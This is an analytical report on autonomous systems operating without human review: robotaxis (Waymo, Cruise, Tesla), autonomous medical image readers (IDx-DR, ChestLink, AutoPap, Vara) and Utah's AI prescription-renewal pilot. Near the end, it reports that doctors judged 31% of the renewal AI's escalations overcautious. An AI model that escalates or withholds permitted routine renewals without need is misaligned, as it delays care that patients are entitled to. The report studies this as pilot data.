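IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall advantage differed widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Yet Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures do not conflict, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but a city official who saw only one of them would be misled.

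Teoh and colleagues at IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same federal reports and found that the descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form. Of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed, at least 20 did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues took airbag deployments from the form itself, but other omissions could have led them to count too few of Waymo's crashes.

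Jang also examined the effect of empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, compared with 66% of comparable crashes by human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars therefore affect how harmful a typical crash is. Jang's study has no mileage data, so it can't be used to test how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with a deployed airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

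Critics also dispute which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes and rejects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. It is reasonable for a city to ask for a comparison with professional drivers, since robotaxis would replace them. Waymo says no public data on taxis and ride-hailing cars would support that comparison across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo's rate is also based on only about three serious crashes, so a small change in what counts as serious could alter the result considerably.

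A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because some of its cars had failed to stop for school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator is now asking whether the recall worked. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 robotaxis and follows reports that the violations continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so the fault may not show up in crash statistics until a car injures a child.

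Nearly all the crash evidence came after Waymo had removed the driver. In 2020, the year it opened its Phoenix service to the public, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. Human drivers would have about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, by Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, so a record of no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safe. Waymo was already operating in San Francisco as well when it published results from its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). Those miles included two collisions of the kind people report to the police.

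Waymo acknowledges that it decides whether a release is "safe enough" beforehand and uses crash data to validate the process later. Some decision has to come before the driverless miles, but Waymo could let outsiders test its judgement by publishing a predicted crash rate before each launch. If the actual rate was close to the prediction, they would have more reason to trust the next prediction.

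### What Cruise did not tell its regulators

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over, a sensible response to many minor collisions, made her injuries worse, and nobody was in the driver's seat to keep the car still.

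Cruise staff briefed regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems impeded or prevented the regulators from seeing that part. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* gives these details from the later investigation, which also found that Cruise kept giving incomplete facts to the media and the public. The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permits, as SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reported. The company then stopped its driverless service in every city, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

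Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They examined how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash, not how it had earlier decided that its cars were ready to drive alone. They criticized "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024). They also concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive, as CBT News reported, and that Cruise had at first believed regulators saw the whole video.

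If that conclusion is right, a rule against lying would not have been enough. Staff who thought the video had played properly could believe they had disclosed everything, while the regulators still did not know the most important fact about the crash. Both agencies had the power to suspend Cruise, but it was of little use until they knew what had happened.

Regulators' dependence on what companies report also weakens the original permit approval. An official who reads an application carefully can find gaps and contradictions, but is unlikely to notice an incident the company left out. Regulators could reduce this dependence by requiring the complete video and vehicle logs immediately after a serious crash, and by routinely checking company reports against police and hospital records.

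Penalties can also encourage candour if they are large enough. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up and offered to pay $75,000. Both sums were small compared with what happened after Cruise lost its permits, when its founders and nine other leaders left and it laid off 24% of its workforce.

Internal approvals have a similar weakness, because Waymo's Safety Board learns about a release largely from the people who evaluated it. To limit this, Waymo has a separate team write its safety case and another reviewer check that team's work for bias. That reviewer also works for Waymo, so this protects against honest mistakes better than against pressure from senior management.

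### Tesla removes its monitors in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a human monitor in the front of each car. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). On 22 January 2026 he announced that rides without a monitor had begun.

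Tesla only partly removed human monitoring. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that "a few" cars in the fleet would run unsupervised and that their share would grow. The Drive reported that monitors were following the driverless taxis in chase cars. A monitor in a chase car is much less able to prevent a mistake than one with a hand near the controls.

In his post, Musk gave no mileage, crash rate or readiness criteria, and didn't say what results would lead Tesla to bring the monitors back. TTNews reported that he had said repeatedly during 2025 that unsupervised rides would start before the end of the year, and that Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% after the announcement. A company that has publicly promised a date, and whose investors reward it for removing the monitor, has a strong incentive to judge its own evidence sufficient, though this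 doesn't show that Tesla acted too early.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging Tesla's decision. Its Austin cars had nine crashes in six months of 2025, while monitors were still on board. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate or compare it with that of human drivers. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes the mileage researchers need, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Tesla publishes safety reports on the Full Self-Driving software in its customers' cars, but those customers have to supervise it, so the reports measure the software and a human driver together.

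California's permit rules did not apply in Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where they did, Tesla's ride-hailing cars still had safety drivers behind the wheel in January, according to Briefly's *Tesla Starts Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors In Austin*.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. Tesla itself certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, described in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine the data behind that certification and how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply. If a regulator later asked for a safety monitor, Tesla could put one back in a conventional car within a day, but a monitor in a Cybercab would have no ordinary controls to take over.

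Crash reports since January give a partial picture. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more with NHTSA in July 2026 and classed one as a collision with a remote operator in control. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues from later filings in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. If correct, that would be a serious warning, but no one can confirm it unless Tesla publishes its driverless mileage.

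### The people who remain

All three companies removed the person in the car but kept staff who could help remotely. Waymo's remote agents advise a car about a confusing scene but do not drive it. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a separate team in the United States, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

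Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to company figures in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One agent can't watch 43 cars the way a safety driver watches one, so agents can look only at the situations that the cars send them. If each request took a minute, 70 agents working without a break could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car.

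In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request remote help, and none answered directly. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Tesla left the question out of its reply, and that Waymo called the figure confidential but said better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile. The companies have a commercial reason to withhold the figure, since competitors could use it to judge how much human labour each car needs. Regulators need it to judge how far the cars can manage alone.

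Remote staff may also steer or brake the car instead of just advising it. An operator who does this is effectively the driver, but has to work from a video feed that may arrive late. Markey found that network delays differed between companies, and Axios reports that operators appear to set their own limits on how much delay is safe. Tesla's remote operators intervened five times in the crash reports that Motorhead examined.

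Federal crash data don't distinguish remote operators who advise a car from those who drive it, because NHTSA's crash form has a single category for both. Cruise used that category for its driverless crashes, while Waymo entered "none". Jang found that counting only the "none" entries as driverless gives 456 crashes for 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including the remote category adds 120.

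As with any exception review, agents can help only with the cases that reach them. The Cruise car had misjudged the collision, so nothing triggered a request for help before it pulled forward. A car that misreads a school bus's signals may likewise drive past the bus without sending a request to an agent.

Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. Its crash figures come from cars that had remote agents on call, so they support removing the driver from the car but are weak evidence of what would happen with fewer agents. Before cutting the number of agents, Waymo would need to know how often an agent's answer prevents a crash, and it cannot work that out from the number of requests alone.

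## Medical image readers authorised to report without a doctor

The developer of a medical image reader can collect evidence before removing the doctor, because specialists can examine the same patients while nobody acts on the software's answers. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, collected nearly all their crash evidence after removing the driver. Disease is also far more common per patient than crashes are per mile, so a trial of several hundred people can be informative. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, relied on such a trial when it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The system's developers call it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

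IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose some of their vision. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations doctors recommend. The developer, IDx, designed the system for primary care clinics, where ordinary staff could photograph a patient's eyes and get a result during the visit.

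### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took four hours of training, then photographed each patient's eyes and sent the images to IDx-DR. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs without seeing IDx-DR's output. Their majority grade was the reference standard.

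The system had to detect "more than mild" disease, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist. Its sensitivity is the share of people with such disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without it whom it clears. For each measure, the trial plan set a target and a lower level that the data had to rule out.

| Measure | Target | Level to rule out | Result | 95% interval |
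|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial met its formal test, which was to rule out the lower levels. The measured sensitivity was also above the 85% target, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is that high. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, but only one of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight.

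These results cover 819 of the 892 people who completed the trial. Another 40 had no usable reference grading. Even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, both still high enough to pass. The system rejected the remaining 33 people's images as too poor to read. It therefore gave a result for 96.1% of the patients with a reference grading, though nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops to widen their pupils first.

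Ten of the 33 people with unreadable images had the disease. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%, but the product's instructions tell clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. IDx-DR therefore has a built-in way to hand over some cases it can't handle, which exception review requires.

### Why the trial is stronger evidence than agreement with a doctor

IDx could have compared the system's answers with those of the patients' own eye doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease identified using the same grading scale. As in the refund shop, software that made the same mistakes as these doctors would have agreed with them more often than software that found every case.

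A reference standard can have a similar weakness if it uses the same images as the software. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten points higher than in the clinics. The experts in that test graded the same flat photographs as the software, so they could not detect some swelling that stereoscopic pictures reveal. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the difference, along with the laboratory test's better photography and less representative patients.

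Fixing the thresholds before a trial removes another source of misleadingly good results. Software like IDx-DR reports disease above a set cut-off, and lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. A company that could choose the cut-off or the performance targets after seeing the results could nearly always find a combination that looked good. IDx froze the software and its cut-off before the trial, and an outside contractor prevented the company from accessing the system or the results. IDx still paid for the study and, with advice from the FDA, helped to choose the performance targets.

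The trial had no group of patients who received the usual examination by a doctor, so it did not test whether IDx-DR is better than a local ophthalmologist. Many patients, though, would realistically not have been examined at all. If half of 100 people with the disease see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, about 36 learn that they have it. If all 100 take the IDx-DR test at their regular clinic, about 87 learn that they have it. This advantage depends on clinics offering the test widely and on patients seeing a specialist afterwards.

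### What the FDA authorised

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and to images from the Topcon NW400 camera. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the system returns a positive or negative result for a readable set of images. The clinic should refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and screen those with a negative result again in 12 months. A specialist therefore checks the positive results, but a patient with a false negative may wait a year for another test.

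The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may find what an earlier one missed. But repeating the test on an unchanged eye would probably repeat the mistake. When IDx tested 24 people ten times each, 23 got the same result every time. The safeguard therefore depends on the disease becoming more visible within a year, or on the patient also having an ordinary eye examination. The FDA's summary recommends these examinations, but fewer than half of patients have them.

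The FDA required a protocol defining which changes to the system could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and the company must make a new submission before selling a version with any such change. The FDA cleared version 2.3 through a separate submission in June 2022, after 269 days. The product is now called LumineticsCore and its maker is called Digital Diagnostics (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). The company ran another study at eight clinics for a version with a cheaper handheld camera (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

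The FDA's conditions for this type of device include staff training, clinical data and warnings on the label. They include no error rate during use at which clinics must stop relying on the device.

### Who is liable for a wrong reading

A patient can usually hold a doctor responsible for reading an image carelessly. With IDx-DR, nobody at the clinic reads the image, and the staff may not know how to. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer has agreed by contract to take on liability in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

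A good argument for this position is that doctors who were liable for every reading would have a reason to send each image to a specialist, which would restore the review that the system was meant to make unnecessary. Liability also gives the manufacturer, which can correct the software, a reason to look for errors. However, a contract between a manufacturer and a clinic does not by itself prevent a patient from suing the clinic, and it is worth little if the manufacturer cannot pay. It would presumably not protect a clinic that used the wrong camera or failed to pass on a referral.

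Makers of other imaging software typically state that the professional using it is responsible for all resulting decisions. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) doubt that this could work when no professional looks at the image. They report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and that no established framework settles who is responsible. The same question of responsibility arises in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

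### Clearing only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only if it finds no abnormality. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit announced in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* that ChestLink had received a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in the EU. Sectra, the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, dates the certification to 2022 in *Oxipit*.

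ChestLink's evidence came from supervised use. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, the developer, Oxipit, said that pilot sites had processed more than 500,000 X-rays, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. The claim is hard to assess without knowing who looked for errors and how. Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* quotes the company as planning to start with the roughly 30% of cases in which the software was extremely confident.

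Because ChestLink reports on its own only when it classes an X-ray as normal, a missed abnormality is a more serious error than a false alarm. If it wrongly flags an X-ray as abnormal, a radiologist reads the image and the hospital loses only the time it hoped to save, but no radiologist sees a tumour that the software classes as normal. The developer can therefore set the cut-off so that the software clears an X-ray only when its confidence is very high, accepting many false alarms in exchange for few misses. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure because it weights both errors equally.

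*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) evaluated such a system on X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The system was ChestLink, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard for 1,529 patients, of whom 1,100 had some abnormality and 617 had a critical one. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal cases (99.1%, interval 98.3% to 99.6%) and 616 of the 617 critical cases. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The comparison on critical findings is fairer, because radiologists may deliberately leave trivial abnormalities out of routine reports.

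The AI correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also wrongly cleared ten abnormal ones, so it would have issued 130 normal reports without a radiologist. One in 13 of those reports would have been wrong by the reference standard, even though the AI's sensitivity was 99.1%. The proportion is high because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormality, and it should be lower where most people are healthy. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia. Some of the others may have been trivial findings, because the study counted those as abnormal too.

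A later Danish study tested several cut-offs for another use of commercial software, disregarding trivial findings. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that 1,231 of the 1,961 patients had a finding that mattered. The approximate counts below are based on percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

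| Sensitivity setting | X-rays correctly cleared, of 730 | X-rays wrongly cleared, of 1,231 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 |

Lowering the setting from 99.9% to 99.0% clears about 15 more normal X-rays for each additional miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only about three more per additional miss. Someone has to decide which trade-off is acceptable for a hospital, since the study's results don't determine that.

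Comparing the software with radiologists also requires looking at how serious their misses are. When the researchers set the AI to the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, both missed the same number of X-rays, but the AI's misses were on average more serious for the patient. Plesner attributed this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's condition, which the AI did not do. He concluded that software that clears X-rays on its own must be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care, and that hospitals should test a chosen cut-off prospectively before using it widely. The study tried its cut-offs on one set of existing X-rays, so it is weaker evidence for any one cut-off than the IDx-DR trial was for its single fixed setting.

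### AutoPap, an earlier case

Regulators had allowed a machine to clear medical samples without a person looking at them 20 years before IDx-DR. AutoPap, made by the US company NeoPath, examined Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for signs of cancer. The FDA first approved it in September 1995 for quality control. Laboratories could use it only to recheck slides that people had already read as negative, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

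NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to read slides first and exempt some from human review. An FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING* reported that the panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. The FDA's approval record of 5 May 1998, reproduced in the device database Beudamed, allows AutoPap to classify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.

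Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, in which AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and false positives than laboratory practice at the time. Unlike the IDx-DR trial, this study gave the FDA evidence about the human process that AutoPap would partly replace. The 25% cap also limited how much work a laboratory could hand over to the machine, regardless of the machine's level of confidence.

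### Radiologists' objections and the replies

Radiologists worry about rare conditions because even a large trial contains few examples of each. A condition present in one X-ray in 1,000 would probably appear only once or twice among the 1,529 in the first Danish study, so the overall sensitivity is almost no evidence of how well the software detects it. Developers can partly address this by testing the software on archived images of known rare cases. Radiologists miss rare conditions too, but they can ask a colleague when they see something unfamiliar.

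Software can also become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment or its patients change. The FDA dealt with part of this problem by authorising IDx-DR for use with only one camera model. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues point out that removing radiologists also removes the usual way of noticing a decline, which is to compare their reports with the software's results and investigate discrepancies. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared.

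Random checks would be much better at detecting a general decline than at detecting occasional serious misses. Suppose software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and ten of them show a serious disease. If radiologists reread a random 5% of the cleared X-rays, they have a 60% chance of finding none of the ten. A hospital would also need to trace patients who later develop a serious illness and recheck their earlier X-rays. Nash and colleagues consider it not enough to rely on staff to report errors, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

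Another objection is that the system can miss incidental findings, which are signs of other diseases that a doctor might notice while looking for something else. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading centre found an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and the system did not flag six of them. It also did not flag 13 of 26 patients with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The system was not designed to find either disease, and its label includes this limitation. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that the benefits of early detection are much better established for retinopathy than for these diseases. Patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination are no worse off, but a patient who skips an examination because of a negative result may miss a chance of early treatment.

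A chest X-ray report of "normal" may be correct but still not enough. Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. They also note that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, since a finding expected after surgery could be alarming in another patient. They want professional bodies or regulators to settle a definition before hospitals use autonomous reporting.

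The effect on radiologists is uncertain. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a research review, suggests that reading long runs of normal screening images may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormality, so removing the normal ones could help. Nash and colleagues fear that removing them would instead leave radiologists with a more tiring workload and less practice at recognising what is normal. They suggest mixing some cleared X-rays back into the list, which would also provide the random checks.

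The argument for autonomous reporting is strongest where patients are waiting for reports. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortage of radiologists in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Yet UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, so hospitals there cannot use ChestLink autonomously even though it has a CE mark. Public support is also limited. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

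### Authorisations in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent authorisation of an autonomous reader, the Berlin company Vara announced on 2 September 2026 a CE mark for software that can report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads all the remaining examinations. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% are normal. Vara's software had received a CE mark in October 2025 for use as an independent second reader, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement.

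Vara says that a study of 461,818 women provided an important part of the evidence for the new certification. MedTech Dive reports that the study, which Vara funded, compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that AI-supported double reading differs from the newly certified mode. The study measured the AI together with people who could correct it, as in California's first 50,000 test miles.

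Vara's certification includes something close to a stop condition. Its monitoring system tracks equipment changes, daily performance, cancer detection and the share of women called back for more tests. If these measures move outside set limits, the system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara's announcement does not give the limits. Some failures would also be hard to detect quickly. If a site normally finds 12 cancers a month, a fall to 11 could mean that the software had begun to miss one in 12, or it could be chance. Each country's screening guidelines will determine whether programmes may use the autonomous mode.

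In the United States, the FDA has given "breakthrough" designations to two products that draft radiology reports but are not meant to issue final ones by themselves. One is Aidoc's software for preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The other is similar software described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's work with a developer but does not authorise sale.

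## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a New York company, has used AI to renew prescriptions for people in Utah since January 2026 under a temporary waiver of state law. It is collecting most of its evidence while it serves patients, whereas IDx completed a trial before the FDA let clinics use its eye test without a doctor. Doctors check Doctronic's first renewals before a pharmacy receives them. Under the plan, they will check later renewals after the pharmacy receives them, and eventually only a sample.

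The software renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed, for changes to the prescription. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a commentary on AI in medicine.

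### The waiver and its three phases

Perrone (2026) notes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a waiver agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

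The licensing division agreed that for twelve months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's software renews a medicine on an approved list. The same protection covers any Doctronic doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A renewal can therefore carry a doctor's name even if no doctor has looked at it. The agreement divides the doctors' checks into three phases.

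| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before release | Share of requests the AI approves, concordance with doctors, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after release | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

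Some published accounts describe the phases differently from the signed agreement. Nonalgorithmic gives the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. Under the agreement, the first threshold is 250 patients across the whole list, and only a written amendment can change that. The list has 191 medicines in at least nine groups, so 250 patients in total means an average of at most 28 per group, while 250 per group would mean at least 2,250 checks before release.

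Some human checks continue in phase three. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic must analyse escalated cases every quarter. An AI judge reviews every conversation, although such judges also make errors.

The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. For example, Doctronic must report concordance but does not have to reach a particular level to enter the next phase. As written, the pilot advances when enough patients have used it. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care. A non-inferiority test could check that promise, but it would need a margin and a comparison group, and the proposal has neither.

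The state later described a stricter rule. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin, but they did not define "consistent safety" with a number. The AI office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, a broader power than California's DMV has over a permit holder. But no predefined result requires it to stop the pilot or return to checking every renewal before release.

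### The 500 urgent-care visits

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a finding that its AI's treatment plans matched those of human clinicians 99.2% of the time. The company shared the figure with Utah regulators (Deseret News, 2026) and cited it in its proposal. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), whose eight authors all own shares in Doctronic.

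The researchers studied 500 consecutive urgent-care video visits in March 2025. The AI first interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The researchers then used an OpenAI language model to compare the two notes. The model rated the leading diagnoses as matching in 405 visits (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%).

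None of these visits tested prescription renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, for which the clinician has to identify a new illness. In a renewal, the patient already has a diagnosis, and the clinician has to judge whether a medicine taken for months or years is still safe at the same dose. A system could be good at identifying new illnesses but miss a slow decline in kidney function that can make the same dose unsafe.

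Clinicians also had the AI's note before they met the patient, which may have drawn them towards its conclusions and made agreement more likely. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their findings show agreement, not accuracy. They recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the AI's note.

In one of the study's published examples, the AI judge rated two plans as compatible even though one started treatment immediately and the other waited for a test. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The AI listed a virus as the most likely cause and recommended a strep test, with an antibiotic only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just had strep, diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. Both plans may have been reasonable, and the physician who reviewed this pair preferred neither note. However, the AI's note did not mention the daughter's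 infection, which had changed the clinician's mind.

A physician reviewed the 97 pairs in which the judge had found different leading diagnoses. (The study's counts do not quite add up, since 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95.)

| Physician's finding | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The diagnoses were really the same, and the judge had missed it | 36 |
| The AI's note was better | 35 |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 |
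| Impossible to tell | 17 |

The judge was therefore wrong about 37% of the pairs it had marked as different. These errors had made Doctronic look worse than it was, and correcting them would raise the match between diagnoses from 81% to about 88%. Wrongly marking pairs as matching would have made it look better, but the physician did not review the 400 or so pairs marked that way. People had checked some randomly chosen pairs while the researchers were preparing the judge's instructions, but the study reports no error rate from those checks. The review also wasn't blind, because the AI's notes were easy to recognise.

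The 99.2% figure for treatment plans therefore depends almost entirely on the AI judge. It was a reasonable basis for a trial in which doctors check everything, but it is very weak evidence for letting the software renew prescriptions without human review.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. These results are more relevant because they concern actual renewals, although the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm the decision. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI on 97% of all recommended renewals.

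ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains that the AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases for reasons including complications and a need for new laboratory work. Doctors thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious. For 1,000 requests, the percentages give these approximate numbers:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
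|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second did not | 43 |
| | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation overcautious | 87 |

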